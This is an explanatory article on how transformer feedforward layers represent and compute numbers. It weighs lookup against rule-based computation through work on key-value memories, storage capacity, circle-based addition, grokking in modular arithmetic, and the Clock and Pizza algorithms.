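# How feedforward layers represent order and number in language models

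## Feedforward layers, number tokens and the two accounts

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which turn each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revise that vector through a stack of layers until it yields a prediction. To complete "347 + 231 =", the model has to produce a vector for 578 from the vectors for 347 and 231 somewhere along the stack. Feedforward layers (often called MLPs), the parts of a transformer that transform one vector at a time, do much of this computation. Researchers disagree about whether these layers retrieve stored answers or apply a rule that also works for sums the model has never met. The difference matters for correcting a wrong number inside a model or checking its arithmetic from within, because a stored answer can be changed on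 its own, while changing a rule also affects other answers.

### From tokens to the residual stream

A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary, and the model then assigns each token a learned starting vector, its embedding. Model families split numbers differently. Meta's openly downloadable Llama 3 models, which many arithmetic experiments use, have one token for each integer from 0 to 999, as Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Convergent Evolution*. OpenAI's recent open models do the same, while Qwen and the early Llama models give every digit its own token, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). Outsiders can only infer how closed models split numbers. The token counts that *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports for two Claude models are consistent with three digits per token.

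The choice of tokens changes what the network must compute in one pass. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, use the sum above as their example. A model with whole-number tokens must compute all three digits of 578 at once, while a model with digit tokens can write the 5, then run again for the 7 with the 5 already in its input. They trained small four-layer transformers on three-digit addition, with numbers written last digit first so that no digit depended on a later one, and tried to read the digits of the result from the internal vector at the equals sign. In models that answered digit by digit, only the first digit to be written was readable. In models that answered with a single token, all three digits were readable by the last layer, however the input was tokenized. Llama 3 must therefore hold the whole answer in one vector,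 so a finding about how it adds may not carry over to Qwen.

At each token position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the step for layer $i$ as

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a$ is the output of attention and $m$ that of the feedforward layer. Attention moves information between positions, which is how the position of the equals sign comes to hold anything about 347 and 231. The feedforward layer then works on that position's vector without looking at the others. After the last layer the model scores every token in the vocabulary against the final vector and turns the scores into probabilities. Since the layers only ever add, a component *promotes* a token if the vector it adds raises that token's score.

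### The feedforward layer and its neurons

In its plain form a feedforward layer has two weight matrices, $K$ and $V$, with a simple nonlinear function $f$ between them. The usual textbook choice for $f$ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For an input vector $x$, and leaving out constant terms,

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V = \sum_{i} f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i .$$

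The right-hand side is the left-hand side multiplied out. Each neuron consists of a vector $k_i$, which is row $i$ of $K$, and a vector $v_i$, which is row $i$ of $V$. The product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when $x$ points in roughly the direction of $k_i$. Applying $f$ to this product gives the neuron's activation, a number that sets how much of $v_i$ is added to the residual stream. The layer's output is the sum of these contributions.

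Most recent models use a gated form instead. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among those with the variant called SwiGLU. Here each neuron takes two readings of the input, through a gate vector $g_i$ and an up vector $u_i$, and multiplies them:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_{i} \mathrm{SiLU}(x \cdot g_i)\,(x \cdot u_i)\, v_i , \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

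SiLU behaves like a smoothed ReLU, with a shallow dip below zero for negative inputs.

The extra factor lets a gated neuron's activation take either sign. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, the same neuron can therefore add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another, whereas a ReLU neuron can only add it. They also compared the directions that neurons read and write in 12 models. In the early-middle layers, many neurons write roughly the same direction that they detect, while neurons in later layers tend more towards removing it. Neurons that write the direction they detect strengthen something already present, which is hard to describe as fetching a stored item.

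### Keys and values

The best-known interpretation of the sum over neurons comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). Feedforward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, but most earlier research had focused on attention. Geva and colleagues observed that the formula is nearly the same as that of a neural memory, an older design that compares an input with a list of keys and returns each key's value weighted by how well the key matches. In this interpretation, $k_i$ is a key and $v_i$ is a value. However, a neural memory normalises the weights to sum to one, so a stronger match for one key reduces the weight of the others, whereas any number of neurons in a feedforward layer can fire at full strength.

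"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined what keys respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, sampling ten of the 4,096 keys in each layer. The study cut off every sentence in the training set after each word in turn and, for each of the 160 sampled keys, kept the 25 fragments that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. They found at least one for every key, 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the fragments. Keys in layers 1 to 9 mostly responded to surface features such as a particular last word, while keys in the upper layers responded more to topics. One key in layer 13 responded to text that breaks off inside a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7".

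To test the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each $v_i$ by the model's output matrix to rank all tokens, then checked whether the top token was the word that actually followed the key's strongest trigger. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 the agreement rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess, but this is still far below what we would expect from a table in which each key retrieves its own continuation. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every one of its neurons. When a neuron did agree with its layer, the word was often a common one like "the" or the input was very short. They suggest that individual neurons may cache such frequent patterns.

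There is good evidence that strong activations have recognisable triggers, but weaker evidence that feedforward layers retrieve "memories". Researchers still use the term. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes attention as passing sequence information to feedforward layers "where memories are stored". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) starts from the same equation to study heuristic neurons, which fire for a simple numerical pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180, and promote matching answers.

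Researchers later doubted that single neurons were the right units, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The favoured replacement was the sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild a model's internal vectors by combining a few directions from a large set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the two on the same tests. In one test, a language model summarises when a feature fires and then predicts its firing on new text. In a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, sparse-autoencoder features scored 0.782 and neurons scored 0.710, or 0.772 when only the ten strongest neurons counted at each token. An annotator who did not know where the features came from saw a clear pattern in 14 of 50 neurons and 15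 of 50 autoencoder features.

The result of 14 in 50 is far below the 160 in 160 that Geva and colleagues found. The models differ, but so do the criteria. Geva and colleagues required only three similar fragments out of 25, which is much easier to meet than a clear pattern over the ten strongest texts. In the control, feedforward layers with random, untrained weights scored 0.679 on the prediction test, not far below the trained neurons' 0.710, so a good part of the score does not reflect what the layer learned in training.

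Arora and colleagues make a stronger case for neurons because they tested how neurons affect the model's output. When all other neurons were held at their average activation, about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference between singular and plural verbs. Earlier comparisons had favoured sparse autoencoders partly because they tested them against the coordinates of the layer's output instead of individual neurons. Each coordinate mixes all the neurons together, and about a hundred times as many coordinates as neurons were needed.

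None of this makes a feedforward layer a lookup table. The key-value form is an algebraic identity, and it holds for every such layer, including an untrained one. Two toy layers show how little it settles. Let the input hold two numbers, $a$ and $b$, as two coordinates. One ReLU neuron has the key $(1,-1)$, another has $(-1,1)$, and both write 1 in the same output direction. The output is

$$\max(a-b,\,0) + \max(b-a,\,0) = |a-b| ,$$

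the distance between the two numbers. With 7 and 3 the first neuron contributes 4 and the second nothing. Two "memories" cover every pair of numbers there is. The second layer has twelve input coordinates, one for each month, and twelve neurons, each with one month as its key and the next month as its value. This one really is a table. Replace the value for January and it returns April after January, with the other eleven answers untouched. The same formula describes both.

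Some recent models contain literal tables. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, present Engram, a module from the Chinese company DeepSeek that computes an address from the last two or three tokens and fetches the vectors stored there. They argue that ordinary transformers have no such operation and have to "simulate retrieval through computation". Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, report that setting the tables of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to zero lowers its accuracy by 36.8 points, more than two-thirds of the original score, on a test of questions about obscure people and works. Its answers stay well formed but contain wrong facts. A table address depends on the tokens alone, and the current state of the residual stream only scales the vectors retrieved. A feedforward layer has no addresses, and each of its neurons receives the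 whole input vector, which by then may hold quantities that appear nowhere in the text, such as a rough estimate of the sum.

### Order, magnitude and cycle

"Number" covers several kinds of structure, and a model can have one without another.

*Order* is which items come before which. The letters of the alphabet are ordered, since F comes before M, but it makes no sense to compare the sizes of the steps between them. A code can stretch or squeeze the spacing between items without changing their order. *Magnitude* also includes how far apart the items are. The number 8 is as far from 5 as 5 is from 2, and a system that adds or subtracts has to respect this. Ranking 3, 30 and 300 correctly shows that a model represents their order, but not that it represents their magnitude, since it might space them equally.

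A *cycle* is a structure in which the last item leads back to the first, as December leads to January. Going forward long enough from any month reaches every other, so each month comes both before and after all the others. A circle represents this well because it puts December and January side by side, while a straight line would put them at opposite ends. A line is better suited to magnitude, because a circle has no largest item.

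The same word can have a place in a sequence, a place in a cycle and a numeric value. August comes before October within a calendar year, the months repeat every year, and August is month number 8. A model asked for the month six months after August could move six steps around a circle of twelve months, or it could compute 6 + 8 = 14 and convert 14 to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B uses the second method. Plain integers also have cycles, since the last digit repeats every ten numbers and odd and even alternate. Number embeddings contain wave-like components, called Fourier features, with matching periods.

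### The lookup account and the computational account

According to the lookup account, a feedforward layer stores separate input-output pairs, so each new case needs a new entry. According to the computational account, the layer applies a rule to structured inputs, and that rule also covers cases it has never seen. The two accounts therefore lead to different predictions about unseen cases.

Testing on unseen cases can help distinguish a lookup table from a learned rule. A pure table has no answer for a missing entry, or returns the answer of a similar one. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) includes a nearest-neighbour baseline, which copies answers from the most similar stored examples. The tests held back each of 49 pairs of operators in turn, and the baseline scored 0% on every pair. A simple feedforward network given the same raw numbers also scored 0% throughout,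 so having the right architecture doesn't guarantee that a network will find the rule.

The test is less conclusive with a real language model. Keys respond by degrees, and a neuron that fires for 347 will fire somewhat for 348 if their vectors are similar, so a table with overlapping entries can get nearby cases right. A rule can also fail on new cases if the vectors for large numbers don't continue the pattern it relies on. Also, few people know which sums were missing from the trillions of words of training text.

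The two accounts also differ in how much storage they need. There are a million ordered pairs of integers from 0 to 999. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 feedforward layers, about 459,000 altogether, so a table with a separate neuron for each pair would not fit even if the model did nothing except add. The distance rule above needed two neurons. This count is evidence only against a table with one neuron per pair, because stored entries can share neurons. Literal tables can take a lot of storage even when entries are shared. Cheng and colleagues call it intractable to keep a row for every possible short sequence of tokens, so they let sequences share rows. Even so, the tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash take up 203 gigabytes, 40% of the stored model.

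The accounts also differ on whether the network needs intermediate quantities to get from question to answer. A rule that works in steps produces them, such as a carried 1, the last digit of the sum, or the 14 on the way from August to February. If the network follows such a rule, changing its 14 to a 15 should move the answer to March. A lookup table doesn't need these quantities, but finding a 14 doesn't refute the lookup account, because a network may contain a quantity that it never uses. To support the rule account, an experiment has to show that later layers depend on the 14 in the way the rule requires.

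A model seems likely to mix lookup and computation. Schoolchildren do this when they add long numbers using a memorised table of a hundred digit sums and a rule for carrying. A model could likewise look up that August is 8, add 6 to get 14, and look up which month 14 stands for. Heuristic neurons don't fit neatly into either category. Each one resembles a table entry whose key is a range of results, but many of them together might pick out the answer to a sum that no entry contains. The question of whether a model uses lookup or computation therefore has to specify a layer and a step before an experiment can answer it.

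### Probes, ablation and activation patching

Most of the experiments rely on three techniques.

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read a quantity out of a network's internal vectors. For example, Fu and colleagues train a simple classifier to recover a number's remainder after division by 10 from its embedding. A successful probe shows that the quantity can be read from the vectors, but the network may not use it. Baeumel and colleagues add that a probe's failure does not prove the quantity is absent.

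*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, to see what the model can no longer do. Setting it to zero is simpler but can push the network into states it never enters in normal use, which may cause some of the lost performance.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes *activation patching* as overwriting some of a model's internal activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. If the answer changes to the one the copied activations imply, this suggests that the model uses them. However, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites work in which patching part of a vector changed behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway.

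## What theory says a feedforward layer can store or compute

Researchers can set a feedforward layer's weights by hand and prove what the layer then does. Some of these constructions let a layer store a long list of arbitrary facts, and others let it add numbers whose sum it has never stored. They show what a layer can do, but a trained model may end up with quite different weights.

### Storing arbitrary facts

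Suppose a layer has to hold $F$ facts with no pattern to them, such as the capital of each country. Each fact pairs an input vector $x_i$ with an answer vector $y_i$. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) say that a layer stores the facts if its output for each $x_i$ has a larger dot product with $y_i$ than with any other answer vector. The output can differ from $y_i$ as long as $y_i$ gets the highest score. A language model ranks possible next tokens by the same kind of score.

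The simplest design gives every fact its own neurons. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses three neurons for each possible pair of subject and answer, so the layer grows very quickly. Facts can also share weights. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, begin with a single matrix, the sum of one small matrix per fact:

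$$W = \sum_{i} y_i x_i^{\top}, \qquad W x_1 = y_1\,(x_1 \cdot x_1) + \sum_{i \neq 1} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_1).$$

If the input vectors have length 1, the first term of $Wx_1$ is the right answer, and the remaining terms are cross-talk from the other facts. Perpendicular input vectors produce no cross-talk, but a space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ perpendicular directions, so the matrix would hold only $d$ facts. Random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular, so by accepting a little cross-talk, Nichani and colleagues store a number of facts close to $d^2$, the number of weights in the matrix. For large matrices and random vectors, *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) gives the exact limit on the number of facts $F$ as $F \log F = d^2/2$, or roughly 46,000 facts when $d = 1{,}000$.

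Both results assume that every input has a different answer. Addition doesn't meet this condition, since 27 + 48 and 30 + 45 both equal 75. Nichani and colleagues warn that a matrix may hold as few as $d$ facts when inputs share answers. But they state the condition only for the single matrix, and they prove that a feedforward layer's capacity also grows nearly in proportion to its number of weights.

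Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, apply the same recipe to a gated layer without the SiLU, so that each activation is a plain product. The input weights are random. Only the output weights depend on the facts, and each fact adds its answer vector multiplied by the activations that its input produces. The name comes from Hebbian learning, an old rule that strengthens the connection between units that are active together. The resulting layer compares a new input $x$ with every stored $x_i$ by approximately $(x \cdot x_i)^2$. Squaring leaves a perfect match at 1 but shrinks an overlap of 0.1 to 0.01, which suppresses cross-talk. For evenly spread vectors and $m$ neurons, Garcia and colleagues prove that the right answer beats every wrong one by at least

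$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The layer therefore needs a number of weights proportional to $F \log F$. No design can grow more slowly, because picking one of $F$ answers takes $\log_2 F$ bits and a weight of fixed precision holds a fixed number of bits. Inside a transformer the lead over wrong answers also has to stay clearly above zero, since attention delivers a slightly noisy version of $x_i$.

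Dugan and colleagues had reached the same growth rate in a different way. Their gated layer turns each input into a short code, whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of answers, and a linear map expands the code into a vector that selects the right answer. The layer needs more weights when the answer vectors lie close together. If a model gives neighbouring numbers similar vectors, storing a table of sums should therefore take more weights than storing an equally long table of capitals.

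Neither construction fully explains the layers that training produces. Garcia and colleagues' best layer needed 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the one from Nichani and colleagues, but 6 to 10 times more than a layer trained by gradient descent.

*MLPs are Hebbians* also contains a theorem that any feedforward layer, after a suitable rescaling, is equivalent to a Hebbian memory of stored examples. This includes layers that compute their answers, such as the two-neuron layer that returns the distance $|a-b|$. A rescaled memory of two examples, (7, 3) with answer 4 and (2, 5) with answer 3, reproduces that layer exactly and gives the right distance for every other pair. Like the key-value formula, the theorem describes a way of writing the layer down, and is not evidence that the layer looks up its answers.

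### Whether a table of sums would fit

A gated feedforward layer can store a lookup table using far fewer neurons than the table has entries. In an example adapted slightly from Dugan and colleagues, the input has 100 coordinates for the first number and 100 for the second, with a single 1 in each block. Neuron 27 has a gate that opens only if the first number is 27, and its up vector holds one entry for each possible second number. When the first number is 27 and the second is 48, multiplying the gate's output by the up vector's output gives entry 48 of that vector. With one such neuron for each possible first number, 100 neurons can hold 10,000 arbitrary entries.

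Bits are a better measure of storage capacity. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts and searched for the smallest model that learned them all. For 1,560 facts or more, the models stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter. Earlier studies had measured about 2 and about 3.6 bits per parameter.

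A table of sums for every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries. Each entry is one of 1,999 possible answers, which takes about 11 bits to store. At 2 bits per parameter, the table would need 5.5 million parameters, or roughly 3% of the approximately 176 million in one feedforward layer of Llama 3.1 8B. This estimate is rough, since the layer has many other functions and nearly every sum would have to appear in the training data. But it suggests that lack of space is a poor argument against lookup for numbers of this size.

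The measured bits may be stored outside the feedforward layer. In the largest experiment by Basareh and colleagues, the facts amounted to about 700,000 bits, and the embedding table made up 99% of the parameters. Attention and the feedforward layer together had 4,617 parameters, which could hold only about 148,000 bits at 32 bits each, so most of the information must have been in the embeddings.

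In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested this division of labour. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations such as birthplace or occupation. They then froze the trained feedforward layer and rewrote the subjects' embeddings to encode new random facts. Without further training, the model answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly. The feedforward layer had learned a general way to select the part of a subject's vector that matches the relation in the question. When they instead fixed the embeddings at random values from the start, the facts had to be stored in the other weights, and learning all 16 relations required vectors of at least 512 dimensions instead of 128.

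A model can therefore recall arbitrary facts perfectly while its feedforward layer stores hardly any of them. The same may be true of arithmetic, since the feedforward layer has much less to compute if the embeddings already arrange numbers in a useful way.

### Adding by angles

One useful way to represent numbers is to place them on a circle. If the circle has period $T$, the number $n$ sits at the angle $360° \times n/T$, and the model stores the cosine and sine of that angle as two coordinates. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. A full turn returns the point to its start, so a circle of period 10 keeps only the last digit.

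The network has the coordinates and not the angles themselves, so it needs the sum formulas from trigonometry. For numbers at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) gives these formulas as the step that attention and the feedforward layer together approximate in a small transformer, and describes how the model can read out the result. Each candidate answer has an angle $\gamma$ and an output vector with coordinates $(\cos\gamma, \sin\gamma)$. Its dot product with the computed point is

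$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma = \cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $\gamma$ equals $\alpha+\beta$, up to full turns. With circles of several periods, the right answer gets the maximum from every circle, while the scores of wrong answers partly cancel.

Every term in the sum formulas multiplies a sine or cosine of the first number's angle by a sine or cosine of the second's. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, the network therefore needs multiplication to add. Adding the two points doesn't work, because their sum points to the angle halfway between them. No other method that treats the two numbers separately and adds the results can work either. Suppose $\cos(\alpha+\beta)$ were the sum of one function of the first digit and another of the second. Then the value for 0 + 0 plus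 the value for 5 + 5 would have to equal the value for 0 + 5 plus the value for 5 + 0, since both totals contain the same four terms. But on the period-10 circle, the first total is 1 + 1 = 2 and the second is −1 − 1 = −2.

A gated neuron multiplies two readings by design. If its gate vector reads $\cos\alpha$ and its up vector reads $\cos\beta$, its activation is $\mathrm{SiLU}(\cos\alpha)\cos\beta$. This is close to the desired product but bent by the SiLU. A second neuron removes the error, because

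$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z) - \mathrm{SiLU}(-z) = z .$$

The second neuron has the same up vector but the opposite gate and output vectors. The pair writes exactly $\cos\alpha\cos\beta$. The sum formulas contain four products, so eight gated neurons, two for each product, can add any two numbers on one circle. A trained model may do this less neatly, but Feucht and colleagues found that just 28 gated neurons do most of the addition in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

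Layers without gates can compute products by squaring sums, since $(a+b)^2 = a^2 + 2ab + b^2$. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) uses this to write down weights for a two-layer network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by $p$. Each neuron squares the sum of two cosines, one for each number. The square contains the wanted wave, which depends on the sum of the two numbers, and several unwanted ones. Gromov shifts the waves by a different random amount in each neuron so that the wanted waves line up at the output and the others largely cancel. The same weights work with ReLU, which only approximates a square, but this takes more neurons.

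The number of neurons needed to compute a rule depends on the nonlinearity. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves that two sine neurons can compute the remainder when a sum of $m$ numbers is divided by $p$, for any fixed $m$. A ReLU layer without constant terms needs at least $(m-p)/(p+2)$ neurons, so it needs at least 83 to find the last digit of a sum of 1,000 single-digit numbers. For the last digit of a sum of two numbers, the bound is negative, so it doesn't limit how small the layer can be.

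### Working out 27 + 48

Each step on the period-10 circle is 36 degrees. The number 27 sits at the same place as 7, at 252 degrees, and 48 sits with 8 at 288 degrees. Their coordinates are about (−0.309, −0.951) and (0.309, −0.951). The sum formulas give

$$\cos: \; (-0.309)(0.309) - (-0.951)(-0.951) = -1,$$
$$\sin: \; (-0.951)(0.309) + (-0.309)(-0.951) = 0 .$$

The point (−1, 0) is at 180 degrees. Adding the angles directly gives the same result, since 252 + 288 = 540, which is one full turn plus 180. Five steps of 36 degrees make 180, so the last digit is 5.

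The answer could still be 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 195. To choose among these, the model needs a rough estimate of the answer. If it also represents numbers along a straight line, it can get this estimate by adding the two numbers' positions, which takes no multiplication. The candidates are 10 apart, so any estimate less than 5 away from the true answer is closer to the right candidate than to any other. For example, an estimate of 72 selects 75, which is 3 away, over 65, which is 7 away.

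The model can combine both clues in one score for each candidate $c$. One simple choice is the cosine from the circle minus $0.01 \times (c-72)^2$:

| Candidate | Score from the circle | Penalty for size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 74 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| 75 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 76 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 85 | 1.00 | 1.69 | −0.69 |

The candidate 74 is closer to the size estimate than 75 is, but its last digit is wrong. The candidates 65 and 85 have the right last digit but are too far from the estimate. No step carries a 1 from the units to the tens, because the estimate already takes both full numbers into account.

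### Small tables inside larger calculations

A full table of sums for the numbers from 0 to 99 needs 10,000 entries, one for each ordered pair, and the method above needs far less. A model without a circle could look up the last digit in a table with 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, and use the same size estimate. For numbers up to 999, the full table grows to a million entries, while the digit table still has 100. But the size estimate gets harder, because it must still be within 5 of the true sum, which may be as large as 1,998. A second circle of period 100 would help because it separates 75 from 65, so the estimate would only have to distinguish 75 from 175.

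These savings are possible because addition has a structure that few tables share. As Gromov's count implies, there are $10^{100}$ ways to fill a ten-by-ten table with digits, and nearly all of them follow no rule. A layer that stores entries can hold any of these tables without being made larger, but the circle works only for addition and a few related operations.

The digit table is a lookup table, but a model that used it would have no entry for 27 + 48. The model could still answer that sum without having seen it before, as the computational account predicts, by using the table as one step in a computation. The lookup and computational accounts are therefore better understood as two ends of a range. A single network may even combine a rule with stored exceptions, as Liu and Lu (2026) suggest in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* for small networks trained on partly wrong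 sums.

A model's place on this range also determines how many answers change when someone edits one of its parts. Editing one entry in a full table changes only one answer. In the digit table, changing the entry for 7 + 8 from 5 to 6 alters all 100 sums in which the first number ends in 7 and the second in 8, so the answer to 27 + 48 becomes 76. In the circle method, turning the computed point by one extra step of 36 degrees changes the last digit of all 10,000 answers.

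## Small networks trained on arithmetic

Hand-built weights show what a feedforward layer can do. To find out what training produces, researchers train small networks on a single arithmetic task, where they can inspect every weight and test every possible input. The usual task is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. For $p = 113$, the answer to 60 + 70 is 17. The numbers form a cycle in which 0 follows 112, and there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs.

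### From memorised pairs to a rule

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons on 30% of these pairs for 40,000 passes. They used weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but still failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump *grokking*.

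The network at first behaved like a table of about 3,800 entries, then like a rule that also covered the other 8,900 pairs. To find the rule, Nanda and colleagues broke the trained weights down into waves. The embeddings contained only six of the 56 possible frequencies to any extent, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wave of frequency 14 repeats 14 times as the number runs from 0 to 112, so its period is 113/14, or about 8.1.

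The map from neurons to answer scores had only ten important directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five circles. Along each direction, the cosine or sine of the sum's angle accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' activations, as the angle-addition formulas predict. Ablations showed that the network relied on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the answer scores made the loss (the measure of error used in training) much worse, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

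Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to track how the rule developed. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after removing the five frequencies from the scores. Memorised answers should mostly survive this, because they don't depend on a few waves. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only these frequencies remain, so it falls as the rule improves. The two measures separate three phases:

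| Passes | Loss on training pairs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | falls | falls | high | high |
| 1,400–9,400 | stays low | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| 9,400–14,000 | stays low | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

In the middle phase, the network came to depend on the circles even for pairs it had already memorised. It contained both memorised answers and a rule, but its answers to unseen pairs were still poor. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. A test on unseen pairs after 9,000 passes would have suggested that the network had only memorised answers, although most of the rule was already there.

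The delay depends on the training conditions. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or a similar constraint, and with enough training pairs the delay disappeared. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation, but the loss on unseen pairs fell sharply while the weights were still growing. In the 2023 network, the weights were shrinking at that point. The 2026 paper also reports that the memorising network could answer 9 + 5 if it had seen 5 + 9, because the network first adds the two embeddings, so both questions produce the same input. If a test set includes such mirrored pairs, a network that has memorised its answers will seem to generalise more than it does.

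### Competition between frequencies

The circles a network ends up with vary between training runs. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo et al., 2024) tracked every frequency during training. The random starting embeddings contain all of them at similar strengths, but only three to five survive. A frequency's strength at the start predicted how often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. When Ding and colleagues made one frequency much stronger than the rest before training, it survived almost every time. He et al. trace the competition to single neurons. Each neuron starts with a mixture of frequencies, and a frequency that starts strong and has well-matched input and output weights grows fastest and comes to dominate that neuron.

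One circle could be enough in principle, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than its nearest competitors. For $p = 59$, the nearest wrong candidate on the circle scores $\cos(6.1°)$, or 99.4% of the maximum. Extra circles usually widen the gap. When Ding and colleagues kept only one circle, the network failed. With two circles the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) prove that the number of randomly chosen circles needed for a clear gap grows only with the logarithm of $p$. The number of frequencies in their trained networks grew at about this rate.

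Two networks can therefore use the same method without sharing any circles, so anyone who wants to edit the calculation has to find the circles again in each network.

### Clock and Pizza

The angle-addition formulas require multiplication, which Nanda and colleagues attributed to attention and the feedforward layer together. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate their roles by training an ordinary one-layer transformer and a variant with fixed attention, which always passes on the same equal mixture of the two numbers. Both models learned addition with $p = 59$ and placed the numbers on circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that they used different algorithms.

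Both algorithms are easier to follow on a twelve-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. With 12 at 0 degrees, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The *Clock* algorithm adds these angles to get 390 degrees, which is equivalent to 30 degrees, the position of 1. Adding angles this way requires multiplying their sines and cosines, which attention can do because it multiplies each token's vector by a weight that also depends on the tokens.

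The *Pizza* algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, at 15 degrees and about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling this angle gives 30 degrees, the right answer. The midpoint of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, is at 195 degrees, on the same line but on the other side of the centre. Doubling 195 degrees gives 390, so the answer is again 1. Each answer has its own line through the centre, and these lines divide the disc into slices. A ReLU layer can double an angle $t$ approximately, because

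$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

with an error of at most 0.17, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

Averaging fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. For numbers at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the Pizza algorithm gives a candidate at angle $\gamma$ the score

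$$\left|\cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\right|\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma),$$

while the Clock score has only the second factor. Several circles help, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the next. The fixed-attention network answered 32.8% of the pairs correctly with one of its circles and 91.4% with three.

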